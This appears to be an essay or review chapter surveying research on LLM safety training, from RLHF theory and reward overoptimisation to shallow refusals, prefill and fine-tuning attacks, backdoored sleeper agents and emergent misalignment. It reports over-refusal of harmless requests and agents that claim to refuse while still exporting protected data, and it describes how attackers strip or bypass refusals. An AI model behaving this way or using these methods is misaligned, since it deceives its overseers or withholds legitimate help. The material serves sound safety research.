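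Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) apply the same view in *f-GRPO and Beyond* to training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. The model's above-average answers replace the aligned distribution, and its below-average answers replace the unaligned one. They prove that average reward rises, given unlimited samples per prompt. When training also uses preference data, the proof further assumes that a better-aligned answer never gets a lower reward, an assumption that a faulty reward model can violate.

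### When the reward is only a proxy

The formula takes the reward as given, but a developer has only a reward model's estimate of what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises such an estimate too far. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies.

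At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Then it peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so the two constants determine when to stop. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000. A theory of pressure should supply this kind of advance forecast.

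They also had a partial explanation for the curves. If a proxy were the truth plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A fall suggests that optimisation has reached answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Fresh ratings of the new answers should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, spreading the same distance over k rounds of feedback adds b·d·log k to the gold score.

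The KL penalty, which makes the elegant solution possible, did surprisingly little in these experiments. It raised the proxy score for a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also warn that their curves may not hold for a model capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, which none of their models could do.

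Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. The inventors of DPO had wondered whether it explained a slight decline in one of their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

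The 2022 curves gave no clean rule for how much rating data a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the distance that training may cover. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by only about 41%, and a developer who increases K without collecting more data risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gain. Plain log M did almost as well, however, and slightly better in two of the ten settings. They have yet to test the rule with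 human ratings or with actual training of the model that writes the answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the reference model and the best model, one in each direction. In the bank example at β = 0.25, the divergences are 1.27 and 1.66, and a quarter of their sum is 0.73, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.20 to 0.93. The paper also gives a version of the formula that needs only answers from the model before training, so developers can estimate the available gain in advance. In the paper's tests, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough for this estimate.

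Monteiro Paes and colleagues seem to overstate this result when they say it disproves the square-root relationship reported in earlier research. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their own formula gives a gain of exactly σ√(2·KL), so the relationship holds in that case.

Their analysis of faulty rewards bears more directly on safety. If the proxy's score for an answer is wrong by an amount N, the error enters the best model's probabilities as a factor of exp(N/β). In the bank example, swapping the scores multiplies the odds of complying by about 3,000 at β = 0.25 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors cancel out. But if the same confident-sounding answer misleads all the raters, every reward model will learn the same mistake and averaging won't remove it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic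 errors to future work.

In tests of three common methods on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. So the formula for the best model may poorly describe the model a developer actually gets.

### What better optimisation would not fix

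Even a model that reached the optimum would keep some probability of complying, and this matters more when an attacker chooses the prompt. Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that if training leaves a behaviour with any probability at all, some prompt can bring it out. The Bayesian reading suggests why. Suppose a model complies with the bank request with probability 0.00018, and an attacker adds sentences to the prompt, each five times as likely to occur in a conversation where the assistant complies as in one where it refuses. If the model treats each sentence as independent evidence of which kind of conversation it is in, six such sentences raise the probability of complying to about 74%.

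Real prompts may not work so neatly, and an argument that a harmful prompt exists does not show how hard it is to find. But the argument means developers cannot treat a very low failure rate on ordinary requests as a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) identify 13 tractable problems with RLHF and 10 fundamental ones. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if fully overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

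The tractable problems include careless raters, the difficulty of testing reward models, the loss of variety in a model's answers, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Eight of the fundamental problems concern the human feedback or the reward model, both of which come before the optimisation that the formula describes. One is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

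Comparisons can mislead even when raters are honest. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of action. The first is worth 1, and raters always recognise this. The second is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. Most comparisons will favour the first type, even though the raters' own scores for the second average 4. A model trained to the exact optimum on those comparisons would learn to prefer the worse type.

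The other two fundamental problems concern the trained model. It may behave badly in new situations even if every reward during training was correct, and an agent that pursues reward well may have reasons to acquire power or influence. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is not a complete framework for developing safe AI.

### A theory of training

The shared mathematics unifies these techniques by Friedman's standard, because the RLHF solution, DPO, SFT and simple filters all follow from one principle, that training moves a model towards a target distribution. The principle has also led to new methods and some correct predictions. Critics who call these techniques a collection of tricks are wrong about how they work as training methods.

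But the same mathematics applies to a dangerous model. Any model π that gives some probability to every answer is the optimum for the reward β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The model that writes the bank email 995 times in 1,000 solves the same problem with the scores swapped. The claim that a model is optimal for some reward therefore rules out almost nothing, which is the triviality that Kitcher wanted to exclude. A theory of safety would also need a target, and here the target comes from the ratings rather than the mathematics.

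Generalisation is the larger gap. No term in the solution connects one prompt with another. If training covers only the English version of the bank request, any behaviour on the Portuguese version is consistent with the optimum. In practice the two are connected because the same weights produce both answers, but that connection comes from the network and how it learns. Aouad and colleagues represent the overlap between prompts with a single number, p, which they describe as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises. They assume a value for p, but a theory of safety would have to predict it.

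The mathematics is much better at predicting the effects of optimisation pressure. Developers can use it to forecast how far to optimise and how quickly errors will grow, at least in experiments where another model stands in for human judgement. It also gives a definite prediction about how successive rounds of training combine. Each round multiplies the probabilities left by the previous one, so a month of customer-service training that rewards refusals and scam emails equally should leave the odds between them unchanged. That prediction could easily fail in a real network, where training on one kind of conversation changes weights that other kinds rely on.

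The mathematics is therefore a fairly good theory of training, but not a theory of safety. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, still lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges. Theories of how networks learn may eventually explain how trained behaviour generalises, but for now we need experiments to find out whether a model that learned a refusal in English will also refuse in Portuguese.

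## Evidence that safety training stays close to its examples

The effect of safety training can be limited even within a single answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so refusing to write a fraudulent bank email takes a long series of predictions, and safety training could change all of them or only the first few. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that it mostly changed the first few, which they call shallow safety alignment.

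### How deep a refusal goes

The measurement needs two versions of the same model, one from before safety training and one from after. Qi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, small open models whose developers released both versions. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from a third model that had lost its safeguards, and fed each answer to both versions one token at a time. At position t they computed

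KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the instruction and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the part of the harmful answer written so far. RLHF penalises the same divergence, but over the whole answer instead of the next token. In both models, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. After those first tokens, the chat version predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base version did.

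Ordinary tests can miss this. Suppose a model starts the bank email once in a thousand requests but finishes it nine times in ten once it has started. It will produce about nine emails in ten thousand requests, so it will appear safe. If something else supplies the opening words, the rate rises to nine in ten. Llama's chat version showed a similar pattern. It gave almost no harmful answers by itself, but when researchers supplied the first five tokens of one, it continued in 42% of cases, and with forty tokens it continued in 57%.

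Forcing a model's opening words can also make it safer. Base Llama, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%, and other stock refusals worked nearly as well. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining what usually follows an apology, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the apology likely. Consistent with this, the chat versions opened with a stock phrase on more than 96% of the harmful instructions.

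This is a small example of the first premise of the critics' argument. People who write example answers do not start a scam email and then refuse partway through. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a half-written scam email for the reward model to score. The training samples therefore contain almost nothing from the middle of a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer of up to 100 tokens gives way to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. When given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. Two other kinds of attack, which the new examples did not contain, also succeeded less often. One fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions, and the other from 54.9% to 11.3%. The researchers had used the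 idea of depth to decide what to change and to predict which failures would shrink, so it served partly as a theory. But one attack still succeeded 18.4% of the time, which suggests that depth was only part of the problem.

Later work has found more ways to deepen a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranges preference training in stages. In all three models tested, this suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did. The gain persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO.

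*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) argues instead that the model's internal detection of harm is not shallow. As a harmful answer grows longer, the model's internal state distinguishes it more clearly from a harmless one. Researchers can read this signal easily if they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but it is much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself. This evidence suggests that the shallow part is the connection between detecting harm and refusing.

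Newer models can still be made to give unsafe answers if someone else writes the start of the answer. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families, released between September 2023 and December 2025. Text encouraging the model to comply raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's request, and by about 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's answer. One model's rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. A company that runs its own model can reduce this risk by not letting users write the start of an answer, but Li and colleagues name several commercial services that allow it.

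### What harmless training can undo

According to the formula for the best RLHF model, later training on unrelated requests should not change the odds that the model refuses to write a scam email, but real models don't always behave this way.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning them on Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the harmful instructions. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly reduced safety somewhat less in both models. Fraud was among the four categories in which safety suffered most consistently, so a refusal to write the bank email would probably have been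 lost.

Mixing some refusals into the new training data helped, but adding more soon stopped making a difference. With 250 safety examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

The 2024 paper on shallow alignment repeated the test with narrower harmless tasks and a second model. The figures below are the percentages of harmful instructions that got a harmful answer.

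| Later training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Solving school maths problems | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Llama's safety depended heavily on the fine-tuning task, while Gemma's barely changed. Harmless fine-tuning therefore destroys safety training only sometimes, and a developer who had tried only Gemma, or only the maths problems, would have seen almost no sign of it.

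Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a defence that changes the fine-tuning objective to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens of an answer and only weakly limit changes to later ones. With this defence, Llama's rate after fine-tuning on the conversation summaries was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and it summarised almost as well. This protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses to use this objective, or if the company controls the process.

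These models were small and are now old, but more recent results still show safety behaviour eroding when developers train for something else. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on another model's answers, were consistently less safe than the models they started from. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a model, one given ordinary web text in the last stretch of pretraining and the other safety-related text. Both then went through matched SFT, followed by DPO on people's choices between chatbot answers. During DPO, the web branch's refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points and the safety branch's by 6.8. The difference is modest, and a lower learning rate brought the two branches close together. Still, a developer who compares two models only by their behaviour after SFT may miss a difference that affects how well their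 refusals will last.

### From refusing to acting

An agent could help defraud the neighbour without writing anything objectionable. It could look up her bank, fill in a form and send a message through tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out. Most safety training and testing concerns text, so researchers have examined in several ways whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat comply with them as agents.

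*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an early result from Kumar and colleagues, in which harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when the model controlled a web browser, with no special tricks in the request.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for an odder failure, in which a model refuses in words but takes the forbidden action anyway. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools for tasks such as handling patient records and payroll-style personnel data. In one example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while its tool calls queried and exported the protected data. Every model did this at least sometimes. When the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, there were still 219 cases, but the design called for about 4,500 harmful runs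 with that wording, so outright contradiction was uncommon.

How often the models avoided forbidden tool calls depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The share of runs without a forbidden call differed between the most cautious wording and the one that most encouraged tool use by 21 percentage points in the model least affected and by 57 in the model most affected. A refusal that varies this much with the instructions is hard to describe as a fixed property of the model.

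*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals in chat carry over to tool use. The researchers wrote each harmful request for plain chat, for a setting with tools, and for a setting with tools and added pressure, which gave them 384 matched sets for each of five open models. A program with fixed rules decided whether a tool call was unsafe, and it wrongly flagged only a few per cent of harmless runs. The researchers then counted how many of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call with tools and no added pressure.

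| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Neither the chat column nor the size of the model predicts the other column well. Command R's result looks better than it is, because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every time it did, the call was unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions lowered Gemma's figure to 3% but left Qwen's at 39%.

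Differences in wording may explain some of the gap. The versions with tools named them and the chat versions did not, so the wording changed along with the setting, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refuses a request once in chat might also comply with a reworded version in chat, which would look like a failure to transfer. Still, such inconsistency would have to be common to account for a figure like Qwen's.

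*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) also found that models that work with images became less safe when they used tools such as zooming. This happened in all the leading models tested, and failures to refuse rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms. That would take a failure rate of 10% to about 17%, a much smaller loss of safety than the browser agent's.

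The best evidence that safety training can extend beyond its examples comes from *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which trained models to refuse in text, without any tool calls, and then tested whether they also withheld harmful tool calls on 296 new behaviours. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models withheld the harmful calls and stayed useful on the test's harmless tasks. Refusals can therefore carry over from words to actions without examples of those actions in training. However, they did not carry over cleanly in every model trained with the same recipe, and each model had only one training run.

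### The same lesson by different methods

The training method, as well as the data, may affect what a model learns from its examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open base models in three ways: plain SFT; SFT with a written chain of reasoning before each answer, explaining why the request was safe or harmful; and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

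They then tested each model with 2,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) of a kind not included in the training data, and with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Percentage of prompts | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks that worked | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
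| Gemma-2-9B: jailbreaks that worked | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B: harmless requests refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B: jailbreaks that worked | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Llama's behavior after SFT closely matches the second premise. Training barely reduced its failures on disguised harmful requests, but made it refuse most of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests based roughly on whether they look like its training examples.

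ORPO on Gemma is the strongest counterexample. Training on a limited set of examples stopped nearly all the unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the model also refused almost a third of the harmless requests. SFT with reasoning avoided this over-refusal in Gemma but failed to stop 38.6% of the jailbreaks.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all three models, the directions produced by SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO and rose gradually after training with reasoning. Models trained to do the same thing were therefore computing it differently, and two models with the same test score could fail in different cases.

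The training data differed between methods in this comparison, although Nguyen and colleagues say that only the training objective varied. The two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts, and ORPO used a different set of 11,179. They also cite an earlier comparison by Janiak and colleagues in which ORPO's safety generalised worst of the methods tested, which is hard to reconcile with its performance here. Their measurements also vary somewhat between runs. When they ran the same trained Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

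SFT and DPO affected refusals differently in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa. SFT made the model's refusals more fluent. Adding DPO kept its refusal rate on harmful prompts at 100% and cut wrongful refusals to 11%, but judges then rated about 95% of the refusals as poor Hausa, a problem the refusal rates did not reveal. DPO rewards a refusal for being better than a harmful answer, and even a badly written refusal can meet that standard.

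Among released models, too, training seems to matter more than size. Li and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the safest of their 32 models, ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The three safest all reason before they answer. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025, did worse than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model released more than a year earlier. The study compared finished products that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the ranking is evidence against the idea that safety training is uniformly weak, since some developers do it much better than others.

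### Behaviour that the training never meets

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove harmful behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes how Hubinger's team trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then to pursue a harmful aim. The behaviour persisted through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, which prompts a model to behave badly and then trains it not to. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

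In a smaller example, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger and 100 refusals of requests that did not. On their usual 330 instructions, the model gave the worst kind of answer 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. With the trigger added, it did so 63.3% of the time.

In both experiments the researchers planted the behaviour, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces hidden triggers. Behaviour carefully trained to be conditional may also be unusually hard to remove. But *Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training removes behaviour that its examples never elicit, and the answer doesn't depend on who put the behaviour there. Shallow alignment is a milder case that nobody planted. Llama's tendency to finish a harmful answer survived its safety training because the training never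 covered the middle of one. Once researchers knew where to look, 256 well-chosen examples removed most of that tendency, which gives some support to the idea that behaviour trained to be conditional is unusually hard to remove.

### Narrow fixes and fixes of unknown width

A narrow fix isn't necessarily a serious problem if developers can predict what it will miss, as they can with the filter for the word "password". But nobody can predict with much confidence what safety training will miss.

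Researchers do have some useful predictors. Measuring depth led to a repair that worked beyond its own examples. Gupta and colleagues also found that the internal signal associated with refusal tended to be weaker before an unsafe tool call. In all five models, comparing the signal in one safe run and one unsafe run identified the unsafe one between 76% and 86% of the time. This could help a monitor stop unsafe calls, but measuring the signal requires running the model on the request, so developers can't use it to predict beforehand which requests are likely to lead to unsafe calls.

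Depth did not predict everything either. Llama and Gemma both had shallow refusals by the token-by-token measurement, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised both models' failure rates above 80%. But harmless fine-tuning did much damage only to Llama, although shallowness would have predicted damage to both. ORPO, a broad fix, also gave different results on the two models. It stopped all but 3.4% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks on Gemma but let through more than a fifth on Llama, which a developer could not have predicted from the Gemma result alone.

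## Evidence that safety training changes a model's general behaviour

Training on a narrow set of examples can also change a model's behaviour far beyond what those examples cover. In the best-known case, which researchers discovered by accident, the training made the model less safe.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, were studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but one also suggested baking muffins laced with antifreeze when the researchers entered a prompt about having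 had enough of a husband.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned this way gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning can make a model agree to such requests, but this model gave malicious answers to innocent questions, and did so much more often than models that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing.

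Training on any code might have had the same effect, so researchers needed a control trained on secure code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of four models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, using the same recipe for both. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 (least aligned) to 100 (most aligned).

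| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The flaws in the code caused most of the drop in scores, although secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 5 to 11 points. Good code did not improve any of the models much, but they had little room to improve.

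Emergent misalignment complicates both sides of the argument about safety training. Fine-tuning on 6,000 programming examples affected a model's advice about marriage, so fine-tuning can change more than the cases it covers. Models evidently connect insecure code with other kinds of harm, and a developer might use the same connections to spread good behaviour. But Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding", and it is hard to credit the field with understanding an effect it found by chance. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that the result supports the suspicion that all alignment methods are highly superficial, because a small dataset was enough to misalign the model.

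The effect can also be hidden. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team trained further models to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. Those models behaved normally without the trigger and were strongly misaligned with it. The behaviour trained into the models in *Sleeper Agents* also depended on a trigger, but in this experiment the researchers trained the models only to write insecure code, and the broader misbehaviour developed as a side effect.

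### What changes inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They first showed that the effect is not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, among them health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers from any of these fields, but never when trained on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong ones.

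Safety training gave GPT-4o little protection against this. A version that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Safety training helped somewhat when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for wrong answers. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. Since these models learned only from scores, not from written examples, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

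To find such a representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the activity of each of its 2.1 million features before and after training on bad answers, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

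Wang and colleagues named one influential feature the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Among the models the team examined, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the well-behaved ones. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

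This suggests an explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, because it has to predict what they write. A persona is a consistent character of this sort. Rewarding bad car advice strengthens whichever personas would give bad car advice, and those characters also have views on robbing banks. (A GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance did recommend robbing a bank when asked for quick money.)

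OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined features that had become less active in misaligned models. The feature whose activity fell the most is normally strongest where the assistant's answer begins, and it also responds to web text with the tone of clear, practical advice. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Removing many such features from a model that wasn't misaligned had little effect, so they seem to protect against the toxic persona without being its exact opposite.

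Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour without undoing what the model had learned about writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their starting level even after 180 training steps.

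### How dependable the effect is

Developers who want to rely on broad effects need to know when they occur, but the evidence is mixed. The original experiment produced no misalignment in GPT-4o mini unless a question asked for code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, mostly at the largest sizes. Yet *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

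The mix of training data also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned. Wang and colleagues needed 25% bad answers to produce the effect with health advice and 75% with code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but traced most of this effect to the length of the answers in its data. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. This doesn't show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery in a different experiment, but it does mean that a quick recovery isn't good evidence of a lasting one.

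Rates of misalignment are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and that a model with a low overall rate can still have changed a lot in one kind of behaviour. Several groups have produced emergent misalignment with suitable controls, but researchers still mostly have to run the experiment to find out whether a given model and dataset will produce it.

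### Training for good character

If bad examples can bring out a bad character in a model, training might also bring out a good one without having to list every harm. Le, Williams-King and colleagues tested this in *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), using 66 statements based on personality questionnaires. They trained the model to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits like malice. None of the statements mentioned a specific harm, such as bombs or fraud.

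The researchers used latent adversarial training to make each training example harder. They searched for small disturbances to the model's internal activity that would produce the wrong answer, then trained the model to answer correctly despite them. Earlier versions of the technique used over 150,000 examples, including hundreds or thousands of harmful requests.

On Llama 3 8B, the 66 statements cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 17% to 5%. The success rate of one automated attack, which rewrites a request until it gets through, fell from 26% to 6%. On other collections of harmful requests, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Accuracy on school maths problems barely changed, at 74%, while conventional latent adversarial training cut it from 75% to 46%.

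Le and colleagues also trained a version on reversed answers, so that it agreed with malice and disagreed with care. If the traits were responsible for the gain in safety, this version should have become less safe. It did become less safe against the rewriting attack, which succeeded 38% of the time. But it was safer than the original model against two other attacks. One of these succeeded 3% of the time, down from 25% for the original model and equal to the rate for the properly trained version. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the training procedure and not from the character it was meant to instil.

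Other results are weaker still. On Llama 2, the same method hardly helped, and the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 21% to 20%. The trained Llama 3 also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. Le and colleagues present this as better calibration than the older method, which led to 99.6% being refused, but both models refused nearly all the requests. A bank's security trainer who wanted a sample scam email for staff would probably get nothing from either. Both Llamas had also been through their developer's safety training already, so the statements may have strengthened existing refusals.

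### Moving safety into pretraining

Since the persona account traces a model's characters to its pretraining text, another option is to change that text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* for a small model of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm, filtered them, and had a language model rewrite harmful pages to present the same facts in a context that explained what was wrong. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

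They also turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone refuses a request and explains why, on subjects such as fraud, and then rewrote those conversations as ordinary articles with a moral lesson. The articles matter because a model trained on refusals only in chat might associate them only with chat. They also inserted a marker before harmful passages so that, during use, the system can avoid continuations likely to produce the marker.

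Together these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, but needless refusals rose modestly. Maini and colleagues argue that later training is too brittle to make a model safe, since it is very hard to make a model forget unsafe material it has absorbed. Their case would be stronger if a large model showed the same benefit. There is also some evidence that better pretraining does not protect against emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Tice and colleagues, who compared four mixtures of pretraining data. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

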